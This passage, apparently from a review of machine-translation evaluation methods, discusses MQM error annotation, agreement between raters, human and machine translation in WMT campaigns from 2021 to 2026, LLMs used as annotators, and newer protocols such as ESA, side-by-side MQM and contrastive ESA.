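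Human translators did worse in a few categories. They received more than twice as many penalty points for additions in German and more than four times as many in English, where they also left out more. Freitag and colleagues suggest that translators sometimes sacrifice accuracy to make a text read better.

The gap also varied from document to document. The German human translations scored about 1 on nearly every document. Programs scored almost as well on some documents and much worse on others, and they mostly did badly on the same ones. In Chinese to English, the human scores varied too. The researchers suspected that the translators had merely corrected machine output, but found that they had not. Another possible explanation is that most of the sentences came from Chinese government news pages, whose formal style is hard to translate into English.

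### Expertise or error marking?

Freitag and colleagues call their MQM ratings a "platinum standard" and judge the other evaluations by how closely they match those ratings. A low correlation with MQM shows that two rankings differ, but not which one is right. The study has no independent measure, such as how well readers understood each translation, to decide between them.

The best available check on the MQM ranking is the professional scale, which six other translators used without marking errors. Their ranking was almost the same, so the MQM ranking is unlikely to be a product of MQM's categories or weights. Most automatic evaluators also agreed better with MQM than with WMT's scores. Neither result rules out a preference that professional translators share, such as one for the kinds of choices they would make themselves.

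WMT's evaluation and MQM differed in several ways, including the raters, the number of ratings and whether raters marked errors. For Chinese to English, WMT's raters also compared translations with a reference instead of the source. All four evaluations provided document context, so the study can't show how much context helps. Comparing pairs of evaluations separates the effects of some of the other differences.

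The professional scale and MQM used the same number of raters from the same profession, and differed mainly in whether the raters marked errors. Their system rankings were nearly identical, so marking errors had little effect on the order.

The crowd and professional scales used the same method with different raters, and for Chinese to English the choice of raters made a great difference. Professionals put the lower-ranked human translation 0.26 points ahead of VolcTrans, the best-scoring program under MQM, while crowd workers put it 0.01 points behind. Crowd workers gave one rating per segment and professionals gave three, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap in averages over 2,000 segments. These crowd workers saw the source text, so WMT's use of a reference can't be the only reason its own crowd did badly.

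For German, crowd workers using the 0 to 6 scale came fairly close to the MQM ranking, while WMT's researchers and translators did not. WMT had only about 670 ratings per system, compared with 1,418 on the crowd scale and 4,254 in each professional evaluation. It also rated different documents for different systems, so a system could rank lower because its texts were harder. This sparse and uneven design probably distorted WMT's German ranking more than any lack of expertise did.

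Freitag and colleagues argue that marking errors helps separate systems of similar quality. They point to two Chinese-to-English programs, from DiDi and Tencent, that were 0.04 points apart on the professional scale and 0.29 apart in the published MQM scores. However, MQM scores also cover a wider range. The gap is 9% of the distance between the best and worst systems on the professional scale and 12% under MQM. The gap between the lower-ranked human translation and the best program is 58% of that distance under both methods. Showing that MQM separates close systems better would require comparing these gaps with the random variation in each set of scores.

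For individual segments, the professional scale and MQM agreed much less, with a tau of about 0.5. Some of this disagreement may come from the difference in methods, but two groups of three translators would also disagree if both used MQM. The study had only one MQM group, so it did not measure how much. Averaging over many segments removes much of the disagreement, whatever its cause.

The researchers thought the professional scale was probably good enough for a campaign like WMT, and recommended MQM for comparing systems of nearly equal quality. MQM's clearest advantage in their data is that it shows which errors each system makes.

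### Novices with an error list

Freitag and colleagues did not have crowd workers mark errors, so their results don't show whether MQM would make untrained raters more reliable. The 2015 study by Mariana and colleagues comes closer to testing this. Its nine novice raters were advanced French speakers with no formal translation training. They received less than an hour of MQM training and marked students' English translations of a 144-word news story.

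All nine novices rated one translation that two certified translators also graded. The novices' average score was 61.6% and the experts' was 62.6%. This near-match is weak evidence, because it rests on a single text and two experts, whose scores were 66.9% and 58.3%. The experts also used their professional association's grading method, and the researchers converted their marks to MQM afterwards.

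The novices varied widely in strictness. Their average scores, converted to a scale from 0 to 9, ranged from 4.0 to 8.0, and a statistical analysis confirmed that some raters were consistently harsher than others. Most applied their own standard consistently, so a model could correct for harshness if at least two people rated each translation. Without this correction, a student's grade from a single novice would depend heavily on which novice gave it. Rating was also slow, taking about 12 minutes per translation, compared with the 16 minutes the students had needed to translate the text.

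Student work is a fairly easy test for a novice. A score of 62% means about 38 penalty points per 100 words, so the text contained many errors. The German programs in the 2021 study averaged only 2.4 points per segment. A novice who spots a student's untranslated French pronoun may still miss a subtle mistranslation in a fluent sentence.

### Human and machine translation since 2021

Freitag and colleagues measured the gap between human translators and the programs of 2020. WMT has continued to have raters judge human references alongside the programs, and *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compared their ranks in the MQM evaluations from 2022 to 2024. A reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. The best 2024 reference ranked second of 15 systems, for Japanese to Chinese, and the worst ranked ninth of 19, for English to German. Raters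 found errors in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair.

By 2025, human translations often ranked below the best machine translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that human translations were in the winning cluster, the top group after significance tests, for only 6 of the 15 language pairs that included a human translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the winning cluster for 14 of 16 pairs, and it matched or beat the human translation in 10 of those.

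These results compare programs with the references WMT could obtain, not with the best work people can do. Kocmi and colleagues note that professional translators made the references, but the references don't necessarily get the same checks as sworn or published translations. Several agencies supplied them, and WMT had deliberately picked difficult texts. A translation can also rank high and still be poor. The human translation into Maasai came second with 9.6 points out of 100, just behind Gemini's 9.8.

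The choice of raters may still matter. This table groups the 15 pairs by the people who judged them.

| Raters | Language pairs | Human translation in the winning cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | 6 | 5 |
| Bilingual crowd workers with good records | 6 | 1 |
| Linguists, researchers, students and other annotators at Charles University | 3 | 0 |

The five language pairs include both pairs that WMT judged with MQM. The pattern resembles the 2021 result, but the three groups judged different languages, with references from different agencies, so we can't conclude from it that expertise was the cause. English to Chinese is an exception, because professional raters ranked the human translation below ten programs.

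A second annotation of one language pair also suggests that using less expert raters isn't the whole explanation. Crowd workers had ranked the English-to-Serbian human translation sixth, but they had left some non-existent words unmarked and marked some correct passages as errors, so a machine translation researcher with translation experience annotated 40 documents again. The researcher found that the official evaluation might have underrated the human translation, but that Gemini's was still clearly better. The researcher also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, which made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. An error count would not include this small advantage.

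Human translators did better again in 2026, at least on average. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, recalculated scores from WMT's human evaluation for 16 language pairs and found that human translation from scratch came first of 44 systems. Machine translations that people had corrected came eighth with scores averaged over segments and second with scores averaged over documents. The ranking is only a rough guide because human translations existed for just six of the pairs and raters judged different texts for different systems. The automatic evaluator in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* ranked the corrected translations higher, at 1.3 on average compared with 13.3 for translations from scratch.

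Professional raters clearly preferred human translation in 2020, but later results vary with the language pair, the translator and the rater. WMT also no longer relies on translations made from scratch as references. For its 2026 test of automatic evaluators, WMT (2026) announced that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed.

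## Agreement between raters

Two trained raters who follow the same instructions often mark the same translation differently. In Magdy and colleagues' study of Arabic dialects, agreement between two raters depended heavily on what counted as a match.

| What the two raters had to match | Agreement (F1) |
|---|---|
| Spans that overlap | 0.82 |
| Characters marked as wrong | 0.76 |
| Detailed error type, where spans overlap | 0.48 |
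| Exact spans | 0.44 |
| Span, error type and severity together | 0.39 |

F1 is twice the number of matching marks divided by the total number of marks the two raters made. It is 1 if every mark matches and 0 if none does. These raters mostly noticed the same problems, but they marked different spans of text for them and gave them different labels.

Raters can agree on the errors, the scores or the ranking of systems without agreeing on all three. Suppose one rater marks only "I" as a major error in "I don't speak Spanish!" and another marks only "Spanish". Both give the sentence 5 penalty points, although they found different errors. If both mark "Spanish" but only one considers it major, they agree on the span but not on the score. A rater who always gives twice as many points as a colleague will rank all the systems in the same order, even though their scores rarely match.

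Raters can also agree and be wrong, as when both miss a false friend. They can disagree when one is right. If a translation renders the "dog" of a hurdy-gurdy, a part of the instrument, as an animal, a rater who knows the instrument may mark an error that another rater misses. Checking whether the marks are valid requires outside evidence, such as a test of whether readers understood the text.

### Krippendorff's alpha

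A common measure of agreement on scores is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two raters' scores for the same segment. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two scores in the data, whichever segments they belong to, which is roughly what raters would produce by scoring at random. For numerical scores, researchers often square these differences. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. This example uses invented penalties for four segments.

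| Segment | First rater | Second rater | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so the observed disagreement is 18 / 4 = 4.5. The eight scores make 28 possible pairs, whose squared differences add up to 380, so the expected disagreement is 380 / 28, or about 13.6. Alpha is 1 − 4.5 / 13.6, or about 0.67.

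In segment 3, both raters may have found the same error, with one calling it major and the other minor. If both had called it major, they would both have scored the segment 5, and alpha would be about 0.97. This one disagreement over severity lowers alpha far more than the two errors that only one rater marked.

Alpha also depends on how much the translations differ in quality. Suppose two raters give four good translations the penalties (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). They never differ by more than one minor error, but alpha is only about 0.13, because the scores are so close together that random scoring would produce nearly as much agreement. So alpha can fall as translations improve, even if the raters are as careful as before.

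For categories and severities, Magdy and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Where the two raters' spans overlapped, F1 was nearly the same for broad category (0.66) and severity (0.63), but kappa was 0.68 for category and only 0.43 for severity. This is probably because there are few severity levels, so raters often choose the same one by chance.

### Comparing rankings and spans

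Pairwise ranking agreement is the share of translation pairs that two raters rank the same way. Each pair consists of two translations of the same source, and a rater can score the first higher, the second higher, or both equally. The measure uses only the order of the scores, not their size.

Suppose the four segments in the table are four systems' translations of one source, which makes six pairs. The raters agree on five of them, so their ranking agreement is 0.83. They differ only on the first two translations, to which the second rater gives the same score. If the second rater had given the third translation 5 points, alpha would have risen from 0.67 to 0.97, but ranking agreement would have fallen to 0.67, because that rater would also have scored the third and fourth translations the same.

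Pairwise ranking agreement doesn't correct for chance, and raters who chose one of the three verdicts at random would agree a third of the time. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) therefore also computes alpha on the verdicts.

Character F1 measures agreement on spans. It counts the characters that both raters marked as wrong, with half credit for a character if they gave it different severities:

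character F1 = 2 × (credit for shared characters) / (characters marked by one rater + characters marked by the other)

The three imaginary raters of "I don't speak Spanish!" illustrate character F1. The first marked "I" and "Spanish" as major and "!" as minor, nine characters in all. The second marked "I don't speak" and "Spanish", 20 characters in all. If the second rater also chose major for both, the first two raters share eight characters, and their character F1 is 16 / 29, or 0.55. The third rater marked "I" and "Spanish!" as major. These are the same nine characters the first rater marked, but the exclamation mark gets half credit because the severities differ. Character F1 between the first and third raters is therefore 17 / 18, or 0.94, even though the first counted three errors and the third counted two.

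Real raters agree less than this. In Riley's re-annotation experiment, professional translators marked errors in news translations from WMT 2023. Before anyone reviewed the annotations, character F1 between individual raters ranged from 0.31 to 0.35. Their pairwise ranking agreement was about 0.53 for Chinese to English and 0.57 for English to German.

### Human agreement in 70 language pairs

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao of Apple made the largest comparison so far in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), measuring agreement on three collections of translations. WMT's 2023 data have three rounds of MQM marks for English to German and Chinese to English. Apple's own data have two rounds of MQM marks for 70 language pairs, on multi-paragraph passages from web pages. WMT's 2025 data cover 14 language pairs and use Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which raters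 mark errors without categories and then give their own score from 0 to 100.

In nearly every language pair, alpha for the human scores was below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The few exceptions in Apple's data include translations into English from Russian and Chinese. Agreement was lowest for pairs without English, many of which involve languages with few resources. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, alpha between the two human rounds was negative or close to zero.

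The table shows how well human raters agreed on errors. In all rows except the second and the last, two marks match if they share at least one character; if the row names a severity or category, the marks must share that too.

| Human agreement (F1) | WMT 2023, MQM | Web pages, MQM | WMT 2025, ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlapping span | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Characters | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
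| Major error | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Minor error | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.29 | no categories |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 | no categories |
| Segment has no errors | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

Raters agreed less about awkward style than about mistranslation, as expected, since they can check a mistranslation against the source. They agreed better on major errors than on minor ones in both WMT collections, but not in the web data. They also rarely agreed that an MQM segment was free of errors. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that at least one rater will usually find a small imperfection in a passage several paragraphs long. Length can't be the whole explanation, because most of the 2025 segments were also long, and agreement there was much better.

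Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge that the usual alpha threshold of 0.667 may be unrealistic for a task as subjective as detailed error marking, and that nobody has established a suitable one. Alpha also depends on the range of quality in the translations, so no single threshold can suit every set. The low F1 figures don't have this problem. In the 2023 data, only about half of the raters' marks overlapped with another rater's mark by even one character.

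### High agreement on Egyptian Arabic

In the 2025 data, alpha between the human raters for English to Egyptian Arabic was above 0.90 for every kind of text, far higher than for most other language pairs. Almaghout and colleagues found that about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian. The raters followed instructions to mark each such translation as a single error and give it a score of 0.

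An invented example shows how much this can raise alpha. Two raters score ten translations, and both give 0 to the six that are in the wrong variety. Their scores for the other four are (70, 90), (90, 70), (80, 60) and (60, 80). They differ by 20 points each time. Alpha is −0.40 for these four alone but 0.95 for all ten, because the 20-point differences are small compared with the gap between 0 and the other scores.

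The raters were right to give zeros under the instructions. Their agreement shows that they could recognise the wrong variety of Arabic and that they followed the rule, but not that they would agree on the quality of translations that were in Egyptian Arabic.

### Language models with the raters' instructions

Almaghout and colleagues also gave adapted versions of the raters' guidelines to four language models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. To compare scores, they replaced one round of human marks with a model's marks, recomputed alpha, repeated this for each round and averaged the results. A model did well if its average alpha was at least as high as the alpha between humans.

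| | Humans | Gemini | GPT-OSS | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages: language pairs (of 70) where the model's alpha was higher / lower than the humans' | | 25 / 7 | 25 / 11 | 3 / 55 | 10 / 18 |
| WMT 2025: combinations of language pair and text type (of 44) where it was higher / lower | | 8 / 20 | 3 / 32 | 3 / 28 | 6 / 23 |
| WMT 2023: overlapping spans (F1) | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
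| WMT 2023: minor errors (F1) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| WMT 2025: characters (F1) | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The first two rows count only statistically significant differences. Of Gemini's 25 wins on web pages, 20 came from the 32 language pairs without English, where human raters agreed least. When two people's scores barely match, a model can match either of them slightly better than they match each other and still be unreliable. The researchers warn against using such results to justify replacing the raters. They also tested only for differences, so the lack of a significant difference in many pairs doesn't prove that the model and the humans were equally good.

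The models performed worst on minor errors. For punctuation in the 2023 data, agreement among human raters had an F1 of 0.28, while no model's agreement with them exceeded 0.06. The models also located errors poorly. At least 80% of the character positions they gave did not match the words they quoted, so the researchers searched for those words in the text and used the first match.

In Egyptian Arabic, the models gave high scores to accurate translations in Modern Standard Arabic, although the prompt required a score of 0 for the wrong variety. Alpha between the models and the raters was negative. The disagreement came from a specific fault in the models, which a company could easily miss if it looked only at average agreement over all languages.

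Disagreement can also reveal faults in human annotations. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, Gemini's annotations agreed much more closely with one human round than with the other. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that one round had problems and that models could help find such rounds. This difference in agreement can't by itself prove which round was bad, but it gives a project manager a reason to check.

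These four models are not the newest. The researchers ran Gemini in April and May 2026, turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, and set it to low for GPT-OSS. Newer models may do much better at marking spans. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with professional translators on 225 machine-translated test questions in nine languages. GPT-5.2 reached a character F1 of 0.48, against 0.21 for the older GPT-4o-mini. But only one translator marked each language, so these scores can't be compared with agreement between humans, and the texts differ too much from Apple's to compare the two studies' results directly.

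### Two much-quoted figures

Papers that use MQM data often cite two figures from the 2021 Google study as evidence that the data are reliable, 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. For example, Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) cite them in *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* as agreement between raters that is "significantly better" than under the Scalar Quality Metric and Direct Assessment.

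The figures appear in the journal version that Freitag and colleagues published in December 2021, but not in the April preprint. They sorted each rater's MQM scores for segments into seven bins: exactly 0, above 0 up to 5, above 5 up to 10, and so on, with a separate bin for 25. They measured how well each pair of raters agreed on the bins.

| Agreement between pairs of raters | MQM | Professional 0 to 6 scale |
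|---|---|---|
| English–German, average | 0.584 | 0.304 |
| English–German, lowest to highest pair | 0.536 to 0.663 | 0.221 to 0.447 |
| Chinese–English, average | 0.412 | 0.169 |
| Chinese–English, lowest to highest pair | 0.356 to 0.488 | 0.008 to 0.517 |

The figures therefore measure agreement on coarse scores, not on spans, categories or severities. Freitag and colleagues don't name the coefficient they used, so readers can't tell whether it corrects for chance and can't compare it with an alpha from another study. The table has no figures for Direct Assessment, so it can't support the part of Lu and colleagues' claim that concerns that method.

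Binning can count a large difference in scores as agreement and a small one as disagreement. One minor error scores 1 and one major error scores 5, so both fall into the same bin. In the worked example for alpha, the third pair of scores (5 and 1), which caused most of the reduction in alpha, would count as agreement, while the second (1 and 0) and fourth (6 and 5) would count as disagreement.

Freitag and colleagues chose seven bins to match the seven points of the professional scale, and they assigned documents to raters in the same pattern for both methods. These choices make the comparison fairer, but the result still depends on where the bin boundaries are. The result is reasonable evidence that marking errors made scores more consistent in that study, but it doesn't show that MQM raters agree on 58% of errors.

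### Stable rankings from raters who disagree

A ranking of systems can be reliable even when raters agree little on individual segments. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents from WMT 2022, with three raters for each document. The researchers then compared the system rankings that each pair of raters produced.

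| Kendall's tau between two raters' rankings | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings from a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Rankings from all documents they shared | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The raters agreed much better over many documents because random errors tend to cancel out. If a rater's score for a segment is typically off by 3 points in a random direction, the average of 1,000 such scores is typically off by 3 / √1,000, or about 0.1 points. That is small enough to separate the best German program in the 2021 study from the worst, which were 0.97 points apart, but not programs with similar scores, such as eTranslation and Tencent's. The number of documents may also help explain why the Chinese raters' agreement rose above the German raters'. Each pair of Chinese raters shared about 90 documents, while pairs of German raters shared at most 52.

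Differences in harshness remain after averaging across segments, because a harsh rater is harsh on every segment. In the 2021 study, the six German raters' average scores ranged from 1.69 to 2.45. Freitag and colleagues describe them all as within 20% of the mean, although the harshest was 23% above it. The Chinese-to-English raters' averages ranged from 3.50 to 6.27, all within 30% of the mean.

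These differences are large compared with the differences between systems. Suppose the harshest German rater had marked all of Tohoku's translations and the most lenient all of Online-B's. If harshness raises or lowers every score in proportion, Tohoku's 2.02 would become about 2.5 and Online-B's 2.48 would become about 2.1, so the best system would have ranked below the second-worst. Having each rater mark all ten systems' translations of every document they received prevented this, because a harsh rater adds points to every system and a difficult document affects them all.

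Riley and colleagues tested ways of assigning translations to raters by drawing many simulated studies from their data. They measured how often a second study preserved the direction of every statistically significant difference in the first. For English to German, rankings were about twice as stable when the same rater marked all the translations of a document as when this was not required. Standardising each rater's scores also made rankings more stable, mostly when the assignment was poor.

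One recommendation is to give raters equal shares of the work so that no one person's habits dominate, but the evidence for this is mixed. Equal shares gave more stable rankings for English to German, while very unequal shares did better for English to Chinese. When the goal is to rank systems on a fixed budget, it was also better to have one rater mark each document than to have two raters mark each of half as many documents. Judging the quality of a particular sentence, or measuring how far raters agree, still requires several ratings of the same text.

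In their April 2021 preprint, Freitag and colleagues estimated how many ratings a ranking requires, but they left that section out of the published version. They simulated smaller studies from their own data, with one rating per segment and three consecutive segments per document. All systems were rated on the same segments, but not necessarily by the same raters. They looked for the number of ratings at which the simulated ranking had an expected tau of at least 0.9 with the ranking from the full data. For ten systems, a tau of 0.9 means that about two of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order.

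| | Ratings needed per system | Ratings per system in the full study |
|---|---|---|
| English–German | 951 | 4,254 |
| Chinese–English | 3,720 | 6,000 |

Chinese to English needed almost four times as many ratings, probably because its systems were closer together relative to the variation in their scores. Neither number is a general rule, because the clear gap between human and machine translations in that study makes a high tau easier to reach. A comparison of eight nearly equal systems would need more ratings. Freitag and colleagues also found that 900 ratings per system were more informative when they took only three segments from each document, which let them cover more documents.

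All these estimates concern whether a repeated study would give the same ranking. Riley and colleagues point out that a change that makes rankings more stable could also move them away from the true one. For example, if every rater prefers literal translations, collecting more ratings will make the ranking more stable without correcting for that preference.

### Noise and differences of judgement

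Some disagreement is noise, as when a rater gets tired, misses an error or clicks on the wrong severity. In other cases, two competent raters judge the same words differently. Averaging handles noise well, but it can hide real differences of opinion.

Riley's experiment helps separate these, because raters reviewed both their own earlier marks and other people's without being told whose they were. The percentages are shares of the original number of marks, and each range covers the two language pairs.

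| What reviewers did | Own marks | Another rater's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| Added | 30–41% | 55–59% |

Even when reviewing their own work, raters added roughly one new error for every three they had marked before. They had presumably missed most of these the first time, so this variation is mostly noise. But they deleted about twice as many marks when reviewing another rater's work as when reviewing their own. Some of those deletions must have corrected mistakes, while others reflect a different view of what counts as an error.

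Reviewing error marks slightly raised agreement between separate groups of raters. When both groups' marks had been reviewed, character F1 rose from 0.31–0.35 to 0.36–0.39, and pairwise ranking agreement rose from 0.53–0.58 to 0.57–0.66. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from reviewers' mistakes rather than differences in judgement. When Riley planted false errors among the marks, reviewers left an average of 13% of them unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German, and one German rater left 79%.

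Other evidence points to lasting differences between raters. In the 2021 study, one German rater gave 32% fewer penalty points than average for accuracy but often used the "awkward" category, which another rater hardly used at all. One Chinese-to-English rater gave nearly twice the average penalty for fluency and slightly less than average for accuracy. Each of these raters marked thousands of segments, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for overall harshness wouldn't remove these differences, because the raters were strict about different things. Riley and colleagues read through their own data and also suspected that raters were doing the task correctly but disagreed about which errors were minor and which were major.

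Instructions can sometimes settle disagreements between raters. Thellmann and colleagues found an English test question that mentioned "terrestrial plants" where it should have said "planets". The German translation, *terrestrische Pflanzen*, repeats the mistake. One rater may mark it because the German makes no sense, and another may accept it because it matches the source. Under Google's guidelines, raters should record a source error in such cases, so those who follow the guidelines have a clear answer. Specifications can do the same for units of measurement or forms of address, but they can't easily settle whether a sentence is awkward or how misleading an error has to be to count as major.

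Researchers have also changed the marking task to raise agreement, for instance by showing raters two translations side by side. Agreement can rise because raters miss fewer errors, which makes the marks better, but it can also rise because the new task no longer lets raters record something they disagree about, which loses some information.

Keeping each rater's marks separate preserves information about their disagreement. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) reports that when researchers test automatic evaluators against one person's marks, that person's subjective choices can affect how the evaluators rank. Using several people's marks largely solves this problem. The evaluators' scores also matched the human marks better as the number of raters grew. The paper attributes this to the evaluators reflecting real uncertainty about the errors, but averaging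 out noise could produce the same improvement, so the result doesn't show whether uncertainty or noise caused more of the disagreement.

A published average doesn't show how closely the raters agreed. A segment averages 5 points whether two raters each give it 5 or one gives it 0 and the other 10, but in the second case someone should reread the segment.

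## Simplified, side-by-side and machine-assisted protocols

MQM annotation is slow and requires trained raters, who still disagree about many errors. Researchers have tried to fix these problems by changing what raters see, what they record or which error marks they start from.

| Protocol | What the rater sees | What the rater records |
|---|---|---|
| MQM | One translation | Error spans, categories and severities |
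| Error Span Annotation (ESA) | One translation | Error spans, severities and a score from 0 to 100 |
| Side-by-side MQM | Two translations of the same source | The same as in MQM, for both translations |
| Side-by-side ranking | Two translations of the same source | Which is better, and whether it is much better |
| Contrastive ESA (cESA) | Several translations of the same source | The same as in ESA, for each translation |
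| Re-annotation | One translation with existing error marks | Corrections and additions to the marks |
| RATE | Eight translations in its first test | Error spans, a short list of categories, five severities, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency |

### Marking errors without naming them

ESA is meant to cost less than MQM and to work for languages with no MQM-trained raters. The rater marks each error as major or minor but doesn't say what kind of error it is. For an omission, the rater marks a "missing" tag in the translation. MQM raters highlight the missing words in the source, which is impossible if the source is a video. The rater then scores the segment from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible, and the systems are ranked by these scores. Kocmi and colleagues expected the scores to be more reliable than Direct Assessment scores because the raters have just marked the errors.

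The researchers tested ESA on 13 sets of English-to-German translations from WMT 2023, one of them human. Eight bilingual speakers and ten translators annotated the texts under ESA as two separate groups, and ten professionals with MQM experience annotated the same texts under MQM. They then compared each group's ranking with the one from WMT's own MQM annotation. The ESA ranking and the new MQM ranking each agreed with WMT's on 74 of the 78 pairs, while WMT's Direct Assessment scores did clearly worse.

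ESA was also faster, taking 34 seconds per segment compared with 49 for MQM. The MQM raters earned twice as much per hour, so an ESA segment cost about 35% as much as an MQM segment. The raters also had different backgrounds, so dropping the error categories may not account for all of the time saved.

The ranking was good even though the raters missed most of the errors, so a set of marks can be good enough to rank systems and still be a poor list of what is wrong with each translation. WMT's original raters had marked 3.37 errors per segment, while the new MQM group marked 0.53 and the two ESA groups marked 0.45 and 1.00. The ESA marks overlapped with only 29% of WMT's errors, and the new MQM marks with 32%. Because the overlap was about equally low for both protocols, ESA's lack of error categories can't be the main reason for it.

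Kocmi and colleagues also damaged some translations by replacing a few words with random ones, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense."

| | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged version scored worse than the original | 86% | 78% |
| Rater marked the damaged words | 56% | 76% |

So in at least 30% of cases, ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score without marking the damage. The missing marks do little harm to a ranking based on the scores, but they matter more when the marked spans are used to test whether a program can find errors. The program may lose credit for finding an error that raters left unmarked, such as "squirrels tense".

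Kocmi and colleagues also report better agreement for ESA, with a correlation of 0.48 between the two ESA groups' scores, compared with 0.28 between the new MQM group's and WMT's. This comparison is biased towards ESA, because WMT's MQM raters had used different software and marked more than six times as many errors as the new group. When raters repeated their own work two months later, ESA was more consistent than MQM by ordinary correlation (0.40 against 0.19) but less consistent by Kendall's tau (0.15 against 0.21).

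### Two translations side by side

MQM raters usually judge one translation at a time. If two systems make the same mistake, a rater may mark it in one translation and miss it in the other, which makes the systems look different when they aren't. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* tests a simple remedy in which the rater sees both translations together and marks errors in each as usual.

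The researchers used WMT 2023 news translations from five pairs of systems for each of two language pairs. They paired systems of similar quality so that telling them apart would be hard. The same three professional translators judged each translation under both methods. "Same error marked in both" is the share of errors present in both translations that a rater marked with the same span in each.

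| | Chinese–English, one at a time | Chinese–English, side by side | English–German, one at a time | English–German, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better translation (alpha) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Same error marked in both, systems shown together | 27% | 68% | 45% | 79% |
| Same error marked in both, systems not shown together | 27% | 47% | 46% | 64% |
| Translations with tied scores | 7% | 17% | 7% | 12% |

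Individual raters became much more consistent, but their agreement with one another rose only a little for Chinese to English. This would make sense if side-by-side display mostly keeps raters from overlooking an error in one translation that they have just marked in the other. Raters can still be wrong about what counts as an error, and one who wrongly marks a correct phrase in the first translation may now mark it in the second too.

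Consistency also improved for systems that never appeared together. The researchers suggest that making comparisons sharpened the raters' standards. But they collected the ordinary MQM marks in 2023 and the side-by-side marks in 2024, so another year of practice could also explain some of the gain.

Better agreement did not always come with clearer differences between systems. For English to German, the human translation's lead over GPT-4 was statistically significant with ordinary MQM but not with side-by-side MQM. For Chinese to English, the difference between one pair of systems was significant only with side-by-side MQM. GPT-4 appeared in two of the German pairs and got almost the same score in both, which suggests that its score depended little on the translation beside it.

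The raters also compared translations without marking errors, saying only which was better or much better, or that the two were about the same. The researchers estimate this costs about a third less than MQM. It ranked nine of the ten pairs in the same order as MQM, and the exception was not statistically significant. Agreement was 0.24 in both language pairs, so most of the improvement for German disappeared when raters stopped marking errors. The researchers suspect that weighing accuracy against style in a single judgement is harder than marking the errors first.

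### Several translations and a score for each

Comparing every pair of systems soon becomes a lot of work. With 13 systems there are 78 pairs, and a rater would have to keep rereading the same source. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) show raters several translations of a document at once but still have them score each one separately from 0 to 100. Researchers can then rank systems by their average scores, even if two systems never appear on screen together.

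cESA also gives raters clearer instructions than ESA. Scores go up in steps of 5, and five bands have descriptions. A score of 65 to 80, for example, means a good translation that needs light proofreading, and 20 or below means that someone would have to translate the text again. Raters complete a tutorial first, and can return to earlier screens if they later notice something they missed.

Zouhar and colleagues tested the instructions separately from the number of translations. Professional translators judged four English-to-Japanese translations one at a time, using either ESA or cESA. With cESA, the average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, and the number of errors marked rose from 2.8 to 3.5 per segment. But each segment took 167 seconds instead of 151. Zouhar and colleagues also claim that rankings became more stable, although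 their stability figures are practically the same (0.964 and 0.962).

A second group of translators used cESA on ten translations, with one to four on screen at a time. Stability here is the average Kendall's tau between the ranking from all the data and rankings from random subsets of it.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Seconds per marked error | Average difference between raters' scores | Stability |
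|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 40.5 | 20.0 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 42.2 | 19.0 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 35.3 | 17.0 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 38.2 | 19.0 | 0.797 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which cut the time per segment by 31%. Part of this saving came from raters marking 21% fewer errors than when they saw one translation at a time, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. A drawing in the paper illustrates the idea that raters can catch errors by comparing translations that they would miss in a single one. This may well be true of particular errors, although raters marked fewer overall in this experiment.

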